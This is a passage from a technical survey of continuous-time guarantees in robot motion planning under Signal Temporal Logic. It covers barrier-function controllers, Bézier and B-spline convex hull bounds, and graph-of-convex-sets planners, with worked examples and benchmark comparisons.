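Constraints can conflict, so InitNet's outputs must keep the relevant pairs of sets overlapping at each deadline. But three sets can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, and even a shared point doesn't ensure that the motors can keep the robot there. Training therefore also rewards feasibility, using a score that combines the STL formula, the input limits, and a requirement that the last quantity before the input appears (ψ in the wall example) stay positive while its constraint is active.

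In the main test, a simulated robot controlled by acceleration must reach one region within 2 s and another between 2 and 5 s, while avoiding two obstacles. It updates every 0.1 s. Liu and colleagues compare five controllers from ten random starts:

| Controller | Highest mean robustness in training | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions with random fixed parameters, no learning | Negative (not trained) | Miss the second region |
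| Neural network without a barrier layer | Nearly always below the BarrierNet versions | Several cross an obstacle |
| BarrierNet, multipliers constant during a run | About 0.45 | Several cross an obstacle |
| BarrierNet, multipliers vary with position | About 0.6 | All satisfy the task |
| The same, trained for feasibility as well | About 0.7 | All satisfy the task |

The feasibility-aware version kept positive robustness throughout training, while the version without feasibility awareness sometimes exceeded the input limits. The feasibility-aware version also succeeded from all ten starts in a test with a steered, wheeled robot and three obstacles. In an out-and-back task, versions with and without memory both succeeded from four starts, but the version with memory took a shorter route.

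### Sampling, input limits and model error

Liu and colleagues claim that their controller guarantees the formula is satisfied. Their theorem requires the quadratic program to stay feasible at all times, and the invariance proof requires the barrier condition to hold continuously. The BarrierNet version with constant multipliers relies on the same invariance argument, but several of its simulated trajectories cross an obstacle, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in those simulations.

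Sampling is one possible cause. Liu and colleagues blame it for the poor result of the controller without learning and leave its effects on their own method to future work. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they enforce the condition only at updates, and their robustness score also uses sampled states.

Each simulated run of the acceleration-controlled robot would be easy to check separately, although this would certify only the tested runs. A constant acceleration a held for time τ bends the path away from the straight line between two samples by at most aτ²/8. With acceleration limited to 10 on each axis and updated every 0.1 s, the deviation is at most about 0.018 in the simulation's length units. If every straight segment clears the obstacles by more than that, the continuous path also avoids them.

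Input limits are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues argue that the program is feasible whenever ψ > 0, because a large enough p₂ makes the condition easy to meet. This is true for a single barrier condition at one instant, but it doesn't ensure that a feasible input will exist later. Suppose the robot in the wall example can brake at no more than 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 cm to stop but has only 10 cm. Even with continuous updates and full braking, ψ reaches zero after about 0.08 s and is still falling. Since p₂ multiplies ψ, no value of p₂ helps at that point.

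Training on the feasibility score can make the controller brake earlier, but does not guarantee that it will do so from an untested starting state. In the reported tests, the quadratic program enforces the input limits only during an initial phase. After that, exceeding them only lowers the score. A real motor would cap the input at its limit, and the capped input might violate the barrier condition.

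The theorem also assumes exact dynamics, and Liu and colleagues leave disturbances and model errors to future work. A known bound on the error would be enough to fix the condition. If wheel slip can reduce the corridor robot's speed by up to w, the worst case is ḃ = −αb − w, and b can fall to about −w/α. With w = 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second, the robot may still be 0.6 m from the charger at the deadline. Requiring an extra 0.1 m/s restores the guarantee, as long as the motors can supply it. Raising α also reduces how far b can fall below zero, but it shortens the longest safe hold, 1/α, so the controller must update more often.

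## Bounding a whole curve by its control points

A planner can rule out violations between samples by writing the trajectory as a formula that it can bound over a whole interval. Bézier curves and B-splines work well because a finite list of control points defines the curve, and the curve stays inside the convex hull of those points. The guarantee holds at every instant of the planned curve, but it doesn't ensure that a vehicle can follow that curve.

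### Bézier curves

A Bézier curve of degree n has n + 1 control points, γ₀ to γₙ. As s runs from 0 to 1, the curve is a weighted average of these points:

γ(s) = β₀(s)γ₀ + … + βₙ(s)γₙ, with βₖ(s) = C(n, k) sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is a binomial coefficient, and the weights βₖ are Bernstein polynomials. The weights are never negative and, by the binomial theorem, always sum to one (Marcucci, Halm and colleagues, 2025, *A Biconvex Method for Minimum-Time Motion Planning Through Sequences of Convex Sets*).

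The convex hull property follows from these two facts. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The curve therefore lies in every convex set that contains its control points, including the smallest one, their convex hull. For a linear predicate a·x ≥ c, the proof takes one line. If a·γₖ ≥ c for every control point, then

a·γ(s) = Σ βₖ(s)(a·γₖ) ≥ c Σ βₖ(s) = c

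so n + 1 comparisons prove "always a·x ≥ c" at every instant. The argument extends to any concave g, such as the radius of a ball minus the distance from its centre. The lowest value of g at the control points is then a lower bound on the robustness of "always g ≥ 0".

The derivative of a Bézier curve of degree n with control points γₖ is a Bézier curve of degree n − 1 with control points n(γₖ₊₁ − γₖ). If the motion lasts T seconds, dividing these by T gives the control points for the velocity. A planner can therefore limit the velocity at every instant by limiting these n vectors, and can limit the acceleration in the same way by differentiating again.

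### B-splines

In a single Bézier curve, every control point affects the whole motion. A B-spline of degree p instead joins polynomial pieces at times known as knots, τ₀ ≤ τ₁ ≤ τ₂ and so on. It is also a weighted average of control points, Σ Bᵢ,ₚ(t)γᵢ. The Cox–de Boor recursion builds the weights, or basis functions, one degree at a time:

Bᵢ,₀(t) = 1 if τᵢ ≤ t < τᵢ₊₁, and 0 otherwise

Bᵢ,ₚ(t) = (t − τᵢ)/(τᵢ₊ₚ − τᵢ) · Bᵢ,ₚ₋₁(t) + (τᵢ₊ₚ₊₁ − t)/(τᵢ₊ₚ₊₁ − τᵢ₊₁) · Bᵢ₊₁,ₚ₋₁(t)

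A fraction with a zero denominator counts as zero.

These weights are also non-negative and sum to one, by induction on the degree. At degree 0, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. At each later degree, the recursion divides every old weight Bᵢ,ₚ₋₁ between two new ones, adding a share (t − τᵢ)/(τᵢ₊ₚ − τᵢ) of it to Bᵢ,ₚ and a share (τᵢ₊ₚ − t)/(τᵢ₊ₚ − τᵢ) to Bᵢ₋₁,ₚ. The two shares sum to one, and neither is negative when t is between τᵢ and τᵢ₊ₚ, which is the only range where the old weight is nonzero. The new weights are therefore non-negative and have the same total as the old ones.

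At the ends of the knot list, one of the two new weights may not exist. Planners usually avoid this by repeating the first and last knots p + 1 times, which also makes the curve start and end at its first and last control points.

Each basis function is zero outside the interval from τᵢ to τᵢ₊ₚ₊₁, a property called local support. Between two neighbouring knots, only p + 1 weights are nonzero, so each piece of the curve lies in the hull of p + 1 control points. *Trajectory Replanning for Quadrotors Using Kinodynamic Search and Elastic Optimization* (2019) uses local support to replan part of a flight without changing the rest. Its planner uses degree 5 because the quadrotor needs four continuous derivatives, and a B-spline of degree p has p − 1 at any knot that occurs only once.

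The derivative of a B-spline of degree p is a B-spline of degree p − 1. If the knots are Δ seconds apart, the derivative's control points are (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ)/Δ, except near the ends, so a speed limit of v becomes a limit of vΔ on the distance between neighbouring control points of the original curve. *An Efficient B-spline-Based Kinodynamic Replanning Framework for Quadrotors* (2019) contrasts this with planners that check speed at a finite number of points. Its example limits speed along each axis to 1.2 m/s, which allows about 1.7 m/s along a horizontal diagonal. Keeping the velocity control points inside a ball would limit the overall speed.

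### When the hull is too large

Suppose a drone's height over one second is a cubic Bézier curve with control values 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 m, and it must stay above 0.3 m. The test requires every control value to be above 0.3 m, so it fails because the lowest is 0.2 m. But the height after s seconds is 0.5 − 0.9s + 2.7s² − 1.8s³, which never drops below about 0.413 m. The test is sound but incomplete. It can reject a safe curve because the curve bends towards its inner control points without reaching them.

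Splitting the curve in two makes the hull smaller. De Casteljau's algorithm does this by taking midpoints of neighbouring values until only one remains:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Control values | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 |
| Midpoints | 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 |
| Midpoints of those | 0.425, 0.575 |
| Last midpoint | 0.5 |

The first values in each row, read from top to bottom, are the control values for the first half of the motion: 0.5, 0.35, 0.425 and 0.5. The last values in each row, read from bottom to top, are those for the second half: 0.5, 0.575, 0.65 and 0.5. The motion has not changed, but the lowest control value is now 0.35 m, so the test passes.

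The same split also tightens the bound on speed. The original velocity control values are −0.9, 1.8 and −0.9 m/s, so the trajectory fails the test for a 1 m/s limit. After the split, the values are −0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 m/s for the first half and the same values in reverse order for the second. The bound drops from 1.8 to 0.9 m/s, which is exact because the drone starts out descending at 0.9 m/s.

Further splits tighten the bound quickly. For a cubic,

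γ(1/3) − γ₁ = (8D₁ + D₂)/27, with D₁ = γ₀ − 2γ₁ + γ₂ and D₂ = γ₁ − 2γ₂ + γ₃

so the curve comes within a third of the larger of |D₁| and |D₂| of γ₁. By symmetry, the same holds for γ₂. The hull bound is therefore too low by at most that amount. Halving the time interval divides the limit on these differences by four, whereas halving the sampling step only halves the margin LvΔ/2.

A curve can also be rewritten at a higher degree without changing its shape, which moves the control points closer to it. The options compare as follows for the drone:

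| Representation | Control values | Lower bound on height |
|---|---|---|
| Original cubic | 4 | 0.2 m |
| Rewritten at degree 5 | 6 | 0.32 m |
| Two halves | 7 | 0.35 m |
| Four quarters | 13 | 0.406 m |

Knot insertion is the B-spline equivalent of splitting. It adds a knot and replaces some control points with averages of their neighbours. Repeating every interior knot p times turns each piece into a Bézier curve. In both cases, the new control points are fixed linear combinations of the old ones, so a planner can tighten the test by adding constraints without adding unknowns.

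Converting a piece of an evenly spaced B-spline to Bézier form gives a much tighter hull. *Real-time Trajectory Generation for Quadrotors using B-spline based Non-uniform Kinodynamic Search* (2019) converts each piece before checking speed and acceleration. The paper calls this check non-conservative, but the drone example shows that a check using the Bézier hull can still reject a valid curve.

Tordesillas and How (2020), in *MINVO Basis*, looked for the smallest simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space) that encloses a polynomial curve. They again write the curve as a weighted average, but choose the weights to minimise the simplex's volume. The best weights do not depend on the curve, so one optimisation per degree is enough. For cubics in space, the Bézier tetrahedron has 2.36 times the volume of theirs, and the B-spline one has 254.9 times the volume, or a factor of about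 6.3 in each direction. At degree 7, the Bézier ratio rises to 902.7, so planners that use Bézier hulls are better off with low-degree pieces.

### Obstacles

The hull property keeps a curve inside any convex set that contains its control points, but the space outside an obstacle isn't convex. In the running example, the straight path from 0 to 2 m has only two control points. Both are outside the obstacle, but the path passes through it.

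One solution is to cover part of the free space with overlapping convex sets, called a safe corridor, and assign each piece of the curve to one set. Marcucci and colleagues find fast motions through a given sequence of such sets, with one Bézier curve per set. If the robot spends time T in a set, the acceleration limit involves T², which makes the problem non-convex. Their planner replaces T² with T₀(2T − T₀), where T₀ is the time from the previous iteration. The new limit is convex, and it is at least as strict because T₀(2T − T₀) is never more than T². The planner alternates between fixing the points where the robot changes sets and fixing its velocities there.

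Every iteration produces a valid trajectory, so the planner can stop early. In a small planar example, it found a 7.45 s trajectory in 10 ms, while two general-purpose solvers took 21 and 261 ms to find a 7.40 s trajectory. The planner needs another method to supply the sequence of sets, and a poor sequence can rule out the fastest route.

A planner can also put a separating hyperplane (a line, in the plane) between each piece of the curve and each convex obstacle. If all the piece's control points are on one side and all the obstacle's corners are on the other, the piece cannot touch the obstacle. The planner can optimise the hyperplanes together with the curve, but the constraints then contain products of unknowns, which makes them non-convex.

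Dirckx, Swevers and Decré (2026), in *Accelerated Spline-Based Time-Optimal Motion Planning with Continuous Safety Guarantees*, compute the hyperplanes separately, between iterations of the solver. They fit a linear classifier that separates the robot from the obstacle's corners, and the solver then treats the hyperplane as fixed. In simulation, a round robot had to cross a field of rectangular obstacles as quickly as possible, with 200 trajectories for each number of obstacles:

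| Obstacles | Median time, separate hyperplanes | Median time, joint optimisation | Success, separate | Success, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 36 ms | 100% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 47 ms | 107 ms | 97% | 100% |
| 8 | 84 ms | 204 ms | 87% | 99% |

Computing the hyperplanes separately from the trajectory reduced computation time by up to 59%, but failed more often when there were many obstacles. Dirckx and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the solver having no information about how the hyperplanes will change as the trajectory moves. When both methods succeeded, the trajectories were usually almost equally fast, with a median difference of 0.44% for eight obstacles.

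### Polynomial constraints

Round obstacles allow a more direct test. If a curve γ(t) must stay at least r from a point o, the function

q(t) = |γ(t) − o|² − r²

must never be negative. For a Bézier curve of degree n, q is a polynomial of degree 2n, and its Bernstein coefficients are the control values of a one-dimensional Bézier curve. If none of them is negative, the curve stays clear of the obstacle at every instant. B-splines work the same way. Van Loock, Pipeleers and Swevers (2015), in *B-spline parameterized optimal motion trajectories for robotic systems with guaranteed constraint satisfaction*, derived sufficient conditions on spline coefficients for robots whose dynamics have a polynomial description.

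In the running example, the path through the obstacle gives q(t) = (2t − 1.5)² − 0.09, with coefficients 2.16, −0.84 and 0.16. The first and last coefficients are the values of q at the ends of the path, where the point is clear of the obstacle. The middle coefficient is negative, so the test correctly fails.

The test can also reject safe paths. Shifting the original path c metres to one side adds c² to each coefficient, so the test passes only if c is at least 0.92 m, although 0.3 m is enough to avoid the obstacle. Splitting the path at 0.5 s lowers the required offset to 0.58 m. Splitting again at 0.75 s lowers it to 0.3 m, which is exact because the closest point to the obstacle is now at the end of a piece.

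Splitting usually determines whether q is ever negative, because either all the coefficients become non-negative or a split lands on a point where q is negative. But it can go on forever if q touches zero without crossing it. For example, (3t − 1)² is zero at t = 1/3 and positive everywhere else. Repeated halving never splits the curve exactly at t = 1/3, so the piece containing that point always has a negative coefficient.

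Exact tests avoid this problem. A polynomial of even degree is non-negative from 0 to 1 exactly when it has the form u(t) + t(1 − t)v(t), where u and v are sums of squared polynomials. Marcucci and colleagues considered such tests for their planner but expected them to make it much slower.

*Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) uses a different exact condition, which requires the coefficients to define a polynomial that is non-negative throughout the interval. Its planner alternates between smoothing the curve and repairing violations. To repair a violation, it looks for the time when the polynomial is most negative, corrects the coefficients there, and repeats. In simulations with up to 200 robots exchanging places among spheres, every plan was collision-free at every instant. Planning for 200 robots took two minutes on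 a CPU and 28 seconds on a GPU.

In practice, the repair step stops once it reaches a tolerance, and the experiments add a margin of 0.5 cm. Amiri and colleagues also prove that the cost approaches the global optimum as the number of pieces grows, but the proof assumes an exact repair step and a search over a fine grid of starting curves. The experiments start from heuristic guesses instead of this search.

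### Curves a car can drive

A curve that avoids obstacles is only useful if the vehicle can follow it. Some models are differentially flat, meaning that a few outputs and their derivatives determine the whole state and input. In the kinematic bicycle model of a car, the trajectory of the rear wheel determines the speed, the heading and, through its curvature, the steering angle. Any sufficiently smooth trajectory with nonzero speed therefore satisfies the model exactly, and only the limits on speed, acceleration and steering still need checking.

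The steering limit requires the curvature of the path θ(s), |θ′ × θ″|/|θ′|³, to be at most tan(φ)/ℓ, where φ is the largest steering angle and ℓ is the distance between the axles. This constraint is not polynomial. Freire and Xu (2022), in *Optimal Control for Kinematic Bicycle Model with Continuous-time Safety Guarantees*, replace it with two limits on control points that keep |θ″| below a constant a and |θ′| above a constant m. The steering limit then holds if a ≤ m² tan(φ)/ℓ, a condition they tighten further to make it convex.

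The hull property gives no direct lower limit on |θ′|, because velocity control points of equal length can point in opposite directions and average to zero. Freire and Xu therefore require every velocity control point to have a component of at least m in a fixed direction. The resulting test is sound, but it rules out a U-turn within a single curve.

The method solves three convex problems in turn, for the path, its duration and the speed along it. The duration problem checks limits only at samples, but the final speed problem uses control points again, so the result satisfies the limits at every instant. For a simulated lane change, the method took 28.8 ms on average, compared with 94.3 and 257 ms for two general solvers. Its objective value, which combines duration and acceleration, was 4.5% above the lowest of the three. In a simulated roundabout, the planner ran at 25 Hz, but a simple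 rule handled other cars by moving the end of the path. The theorem covers the car's own limits and a fixed allowed region, but not collisions with those other cars.

### When no polynomial satisfies the dynamics

Many robots take forward, and sometimes sideways, speed commands relative to the direction they are facing, so their position depends on the sine and cosine of the heading. In general, no polynomial satisfies the equations of motion exactly while the robot moves and turns. For example, a robot that drives at 1 m/s and turns at 1 radian per second follows a circle, which is not a polynomial curve. A fourth-order Taylor polynomial stays within 0.3 mm of this circle for half a second, but is about 8 mm off after one second.

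Dirckx and colleagues hold the input constant during each control interval and use Runge–Kutta integration to obtain a polynomial for the state. The hull guarantee applies to this polynomial. To extend the guarantee to the model's exact motion, they would need to bound the integration error and add that bound to the obstacle margin.

MacLin, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds*, face the same difficulty with a four-legged robot that can walk sideways. They use separate polynomials for the position, heading and velocity commands, and impose the equations of motion only on the control points. Obstacle clearance and the velocity limits are polynomial constraints, so the planner enforces them at every instant through their Bernstein coefficients. They treat the equations of motion less strictly because the walking controller can absorb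 a small error in the motion, whereas violating a constraint could cause a collision.

The clearance guarantee therefore covers the position polynomial, and the velocity guarantee covers the commands. A robot that executed those commands perfectly would still deviate slightly from the position polynomial, and any tracking error would be a further source of deviation. MacLin and colleagues model the robot as a disc so the constraint stays polynomial, but this adds about 0.35 m of unnecessary clearance on each side. A rotating rectangle would fit better but would bring the sine and cosine back into the constraint.

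Each plan covers at most one second and uses two pieces of degree 5. In simulation, the robot had to cross 20 m among 25 cylinders. With fixed cylinders, it reached the goal in all 50 trials. Its average mission time was 9.7 s, compared with 15.5 s for a version that could not walk sideways. With moving cylinders, it succeeded in 41 trials and collided in nine. Every other planner in the comparison also collided in five of those nine.

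On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, the median solve time was 16.3 ms, and the robot replanned about 36 times a second. It made 22 crossings among five moving robots, covering 392 m in total, and touched an obstacle in two of the crossings. This probably happened because each plan treats obstacles as fixed at their last perceived positions. In the simulations, those positions updated 15 times a second, so a cylinder moving at 1 m/s could travel almost 7 cm between updates. If the planner had a polynomial prediction of each obstacle's motion, the clearance constraint would remain polynomial and the same test would apply. However, the guarantee would depend on the prediction being correct.

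## Writing a temporal formula as conditions on control points

The convex hull property reduces "this piece of the curve stays in that convex set" to a few inequalities on control points. An STL formula combines many such statements with deadlines and alternatives, so a planner also has to decide which pieces must lie in which sets, and when. The guarantee covers the planned curve at every instant. One method below adds a controller that aims to keep the moving robot inside the same sets.

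### One formula on four pieces

Take a curve made of Bézier pieces, and say that a piece passes a predicate if all its control points lie in a convex set where the predicate holds. For a formula that applies from time 0, with a window from a to b, these conditions are sufficient:

| Formula | Condition on the pieces |
|---|---|
| Always μ | Every piece that overlaps the window passes μ |
| Eventually μ | At least one piece that overlaps the window passes μ |
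| μ₁ until μ₂ | One piece that overlaps the window passes μ₂, and that piece and all earlier ones pass μ₁ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | The pieces meet the condition for φ₁, or they meet the condition for φ₂ |

The rule for "eventually" is stricter than necessary, since the trajectory only has to be in the target for one instant. A planner can relax it by requiring only the first or last control point of a piece to be in the target, because the curve passes through both points.

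Nested formulas need an adjustment like the one Fainekos and Pappas made for samples. If the inner requirement is "reach the charger within 10 s", the piece at the charger must begin within 10 s of the start of the current piece.

For a complete example, let a robot start at (0, 0) in the plane. An obstacle covers x from 3 to 5 m and y from −1 to 1 m, and the goal covers x from 7 to 9 m and the same range of y. The robot must avoid the obstacle for 10 s and reach the goal by 10 s:

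G≤10 (outside the obstacle) ∧ F≤10 (inside the goal)

The space outside the obstacle is not convex, so each piece needs its own side of the obstacle to stay on. Four cubic pieces of 2.5 s each are enough:

| Time | Control points | Condition they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 s | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5), (2.5, 1.5) | Left of the obstacle, x ≤ 3 |
| 2.5–5 s | (2.5, 1.5), (3.5, 1.5), (4.5, 1.5), (5.5, 1.5) | Above it, y ≥ 1 |
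| 5–7.5 s | (5.5, 1.5), (6.5, 1.5), (7, 0.5), (7.5, 0) | Right of it, x ≥ 5 |
| 7.5–10 s | (7.5, 0), (8, −0.5), (8, 0), (8, 0) | Right of it, and inside the goal |

Sixteen comparisons, one for each control point, prove the "always" part. Sixteen more prove that the last piece lies inside the four sides of the goal. The velocity is also continuous, because the last step of each piece equals the first step of the next.

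A planner has to choose the sides as well as the control points. With four possible sides for each of four pieces, and four candidates for the piece in the goal, there are 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 combinations. Once the planner fixes a combination, the remaining problem is convex.

An exact reformulation of "or" can use adjustable weights instead of 0–1 variables, but a solver can still choose the wrong option. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) gives an example in which a point can move anywhere from −1 to 1 and must end within 0.5 of either 2 or −1. Only the second target is reachable. But a solver that starts above 0.5 is closer to the target at 2, so it can shift all the weight to that target, move to 1 and get stuck. The reformulation still contains the correct solution, but whether the solver finds it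 depends on where it starts.

### Mixed-integer programs over Bézier curves

Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2023) kept the 0–1 variables and applied mixed-integer programming to Bézier curves. They aimed for temporal robustness, the amount by which a motion can run early or late and still satisfy the formula. The robustness defined earlier instead measures how far the state can move in space. In the example above, the robot is inside the goal from 7.5 s, so it could run up to 2.5 s late and still meet the deadline.

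Yuan, Quartz and Liu (2024), in *Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Time-Varying Robustness*, return to measuring robustness as distance in space. Ordinary robustness is a single number for the whole motion, so one narrow gap determines the width of the tube everywhere. Their planner instead gives each piece k its own width ρₖ, and they claim that any motion that stays within ρₖ of the curve during each piece also satisfies the formula.

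They build the tube from the ends of each piece. For a predicate that defines a convex polygon or polytope, the first and last control points must be at least rₖ inside every face. The planner also limits the second differences of the control points, and the first and last steps between them, using a bound aₖ on acceleration. Adding up those differences shows that every other control point is within

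εₖ = (3/8)‖aₖ‖Δ²

of one end, where Δ is the duration of the piece. All the control points are therefore at least ρₖ = rₖ − εₖ inside the set, and the hull property extends this to the curve. To stay outside a polytope, both ends must be beyond the same face by rₖ, and 0–1 variables select the face.

This margin can be larger than the one for plain samples. For a straight motion at constant speed v, the limit on the first step forces aₖ to be at least 2v/Δ, although the true acceleration is zero. The margin εₖ is then at least 0.75vΔ, while a speed limit alone requires only 0.5vΔ. A planner could avoid this larger margin by requiring every control point to be ρₖ inside the set, which is also a linear condition.

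The printed encoding also has an error in its time windows. For "eventually" and "until", it allows pieces that begin after the deadline if the plan continues beyond it. With 2.5 s pieces, a 10 s deadline and a 15 s plan, it would accept a first visit at 12.5 s. The fix is to allow only pieces that start by the deadline. The "eventually" windows in the paper's benchmarks all run to the end of the plan, where the error has no effect. (The paper's definition also cuts off every window at the end of the plan, so a required stay that begins near the end can be too short.)

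Yuan and colleagues compared their planner with a mixed-integer planner that samples every 0.2 s and with one that returns piecewise-linear paths. A simulated car then tracked each plan. For 50 s plans, they report:

| Task | Bézier | Sampled | Piecewise linear | Lowest robustness required | Largest tracking error, Bézier | Largest tracking error, piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two regions, avoid two | 0.2 s | 424 s | 0.38 s | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.76 |
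| Several chargers and obstacles | 1.04 s | 8.74 s | 3.98 s | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| Narrow passages | 0.46 s | 155 s | 0.46 s | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Four keys and doors | 5 s | Over 2,500 s | 5.64 s | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.82 |

On shorter plans of 15 to 25 s, the piecewise-linear planner was faster in three of the four tasks. But at both plan lengths, the car's tracking error exceeded the robustness of the piecewise-linear plan in every test, because the car could not follow the sharp corners. The tracking error for the Bézier plans was always below their robustness. These errors were measured in individual simulated runs, so they don't bound the error from a different initial state.

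### Choosing sets by finding a path

Mixed-integer solvers rely on the relaxation, a simpler problem in which the 0–1 variables can take any value between 0 and 1. If the large constant M in the encoding is 100 m and a variable is 0.5, its constraint has 50 m of slack and excludes almost nothing, so the relaxation helps little and the solver has to try many combinations.

A graph of convex sets gives a tighter relaxation. Each vertex has a convex set, and each edge has convex conditions that link a point in one set to a point in the next. The solver chooses a path from start to finish and a point in each set along the path to minimise an objective function. In motion planning, each of these points is the full list of control points for one piece of the curve.

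The problem is still NP-hard, but the relaxation allows edges to be used fractionally and scales the convex sets by the same fractions. A half-used vertex gets a half-sized copy of its set, so the geometric constraints still constrain the relaxed solution. The solver then rounds this solution by picking whole paths from it and solving a convex problem along each.

*Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Kurtz and Lin, 2023) first used this for linear temporal logic. It combines the regions of the workspace with an automaton that records which parts of the task are complete. Linear temporal logic can require a robot to fetch a key before it passes a door, but it has no clock, so it cannot require the robot to fetch the key within 10 s. Two methods from 2026 add deadlines.

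### Clocks, and time as a curve

*Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a timed automaton, which is a finite set of states together with clocks that all run at the same rate. Each state specifies a region where the robot must stay. Each transition specifies a range of allowed clock readings and which clocks reset to zero. A run is accepting if it ends in a designated final state.

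They give a small template for each temporal pattern in their fragment of STL:

| Formula | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Eventually φ, from a to b | Enter φ between a and b |
| Always φ, from a to b | Enter φ by a, and leave no earlier than b |
| φ₁ until φ₂, from a to b | Stay in φ₁, then enter the overlap of φ₁ and φ₂ between a and b |
| Eventually from a to b, always φ from c to d | Enter φ between a + c and b + c, and stay for d − c |
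| Always from a to b, eventually φ from c to d | Enter φ by a + d, return after gaps of at most d − c, and be there at b + c or later |

Here φ stands for a combination of predicates and negated predicates joined by "and". The templates can be joined with "and" and "or", but the fragment excludes arbitrary nesting such as "always (A and eventually B)". For "or", the automata are kept separate, and a run stays in one of them. For "and", every state of one automaton is paired with every state of the other. Each template has at most five states regardless of the length of its time window, but a conjunction of N templates can have up to 5ᴺ states. A task with six keys, six doors and a goal has seven three-state templates, which gives 2,187 states before the planner discards impossible ones.

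Each vertex of the planning graph pairs an automaton state with a convex region that lies inside the region required by that state. In the example with the rectangular obstacle, the regions are the goal and the areas on the obstacle's four sides. One path goes through the vertices "not there yet, left", "not there yet, above", "not there yet, right" and "in the goal". The trajectory avoids the obstacle because no region overlaps the obstacle's interior.

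With fixed 2.5 s pieces, the robot had to be at the upper left of the obstacle at exactly 2.5 s. Chen and colleagues remove this restriction by making time a curve too. Each vertex has control points ν₀, …, ν_K for the position curve and t₀, …, t_K for the time curve, and both curves are functions of a path parameter s from 0 to 1. The time values must increase, so each time within the piece corresponds to one value of s and one position. The solver can now choose when each piece begins and ends.

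The velocity is the derivative of position with respect to s, divided by the derivative of time. This is always a weighted average of the ratios

(νₖ₊₁ − νₖ)/(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

so it obeys any convex velocity limit that all the ratios obey. For example, if the position values are 0, 1 and 4 m and the time values are 0, 1 and 3 s, the ratios are 1 and 1.5 m/s, and the speed stays between them throughout. The planner writes the limit without the division, by requiring each position step to lie in the allowed velocity set scaled by its time step, and this condition is convex.

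Clocks add only linear conditions. Each vertex stores the clock readings at the start of its piece. On an edge, a clock either advances by t_K − t₀ or restarts at zero, and its reading just before the edge must lie in the allowed range. In the example, the durations of the pieces before the goal must add up to at most 10 s.

The soundness theorem states that every feasible solution gives a curve that satisfies the formula in continuous time, starts in the right place, is as smooth as required and respects the velocity limit. The theorem assumes that the automaton accepts only trajectories that satisfy the formula. Chen and colleagues prove this separately for their templates. To prove the theorem, they read the sequence of automaton states from the path and merge neighbouring pieces that share a state. The clock conditions then imply that this sequence is an accepting run. The hull property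 keeps each piece in its convex region, and so in the region the automaton requires at that time.

Chen and colleagues compared their solver with the piecewise-linear method and a sampled mixed-integer planner:

| Task | Graph of convex sets | Piecewise linear | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 5 s in each of two regions, avoid a third | 0.39 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Five keys and doors | 4.5 s | 18.2 s | 3,017 s |
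| Six keys and doors | 33.1 s | 90.9 s | Over 7,200 s |
| Visit four goals, each followed by a base within 10 s | 3.86 s | 12.1 s | 866 s |
| One target from each of three pairs | 1.86 s | 0.3 s | Over 7,200 s |
| Recharge, fetch two keys, reach two targets | 2.76 s | 8.2 s | Over 7,200 s |
| The same in three dimensions, for a quadrotor | 15.68 s | 489 s | Not tested |

The graph times exclude building the automaton and the graph, which took up to 4.6 s and can be done in advance. The four-goal task is outside the fragment and needed its own template. The quadrotor task required a plan that was four times differentiable, and without that requirement the solver took 4.8 s.

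The method also handled many more dimensions, planning for a simulated humanoid with 30 joints in 10.2 s. The robot had to touch one box repeatedly, reach two others between 3 and 6 s, and then keep a hand at a fourth for 2 s. The model fixed the pelvis in place and ignored contact forces. A real six-joint UR-3 arm moved two items from a shelf to a conveyor belt within given time windows, using a plan that took 9.65 s to compute.

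The theorem covers the planned curve and includes no margin for tracking error. Chen and colleagues leave robustness to uncertainty for future work. They argue that smoothness makes a plan executable for differentially flat systems. Smoothness ensures that the necessary inputs exist, but the planner limits only velocity, so a quadrotor plan could still require more thrust than the motors can provide.

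### Moving sets shared by planner and controller

De Carli, Marchesini and Dimarogonas (2026), in *STL-GCS*, replace the automaton's clocks with sets that change over time. For a predicate function h, they use the kind of shrinking set that control barrier functions provide:

b(q, t) = h(q) + κ(t)

Here q is the robot's configuration, such as its position, and r is the required robustness. As in the corridor example, κ falls linearly, but to −r instead of zero. For "always", κ stays at −r throughout the window, and for "eventually", it reaches −r at some time in the window.

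In the example, h is the smallest of x − 7, 9 − x, y + 1 and 1 − y, so h = −7 at the start. With r = 0.1 m and a 10 s deadline, the smallest such set that contains the start is

h(q) + 7.1(1 − t/10) − 0.1 ≥ 0

The robot must reach x = 3.55 m by 5 s. This requirement can be written as a minimum of linear functions of position and time, so the allowed pairs (t, q) form a convex set. De Carli and colleagues therefore treat time as one more coordinate of a B-spline. If every control point of a piece, including its time value, lies in the set, the whole piece does too, so the curve meets both the position and the time requirement.

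Each task passes through a shrinking stage, a stage inside the predicate's set and a completed stage. The planner sequences tasks unless their time windows overlap, in which case it intersects their sets. It then combines the stages with convex regions of free space and searches the resulting graph. Chen and colleagues combine automaton states with convex regions in the same way.

The fragment allows one temporal operator, or two nested ones, on a predicate whose set is convex, as well as "until" between two such predicates. "And" and "or" can join these formulas. Obstacle avoidance is not a convex predicate, so the planner handles it through the regions of free space. De Carli and colleagues derive the planner's soundness from its construction and do not state a separate theorem. The hull property keeps the curve in the sets, and the order of the path ensures that the curve reaches each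 task's predicate set within that task's window.

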